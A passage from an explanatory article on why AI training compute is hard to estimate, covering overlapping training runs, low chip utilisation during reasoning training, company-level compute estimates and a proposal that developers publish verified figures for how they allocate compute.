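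Besides keeping details secret, companies now update models so often that it is unclear where one training run ends and the next begins. The AI Futures Project suspects, for example, that OpenAI made GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by training one base model further in different ways. Reasoning training also makes it harder to estimate FLOP from the number of chips and their running time. According to a calculation in a reply to the forum post, chips may reach only about 12 per cent of their peak speed while a model writes out its attempts at problems, compared with 40 per cent in pre-training. An analyst who assumed 40 per cent throughout would overestimate the compute for that stage more than threefold.

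Estimates of a company's total compute are easier to find. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* covers the leading developers and gives a 90 per cent confidence interval for each. But the total doesn't determine the size of a single training run. A developer that uses a million H100e for a year at 30 per cent utilisation performs about 9.5 × 10²⁷ useful FLOP. Training a model with 5 per cent of that would use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training one with 40 per cent would use nearly 4 × 10²⁷.

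Companies could close part of this gap without revealing their methods. In November, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies publish verified figures for how they allocate their compute. Forecasters could then see how much went to training, experiments and customers, and test whether a company's progress had accelerated without a matching increase in the compute behind it.
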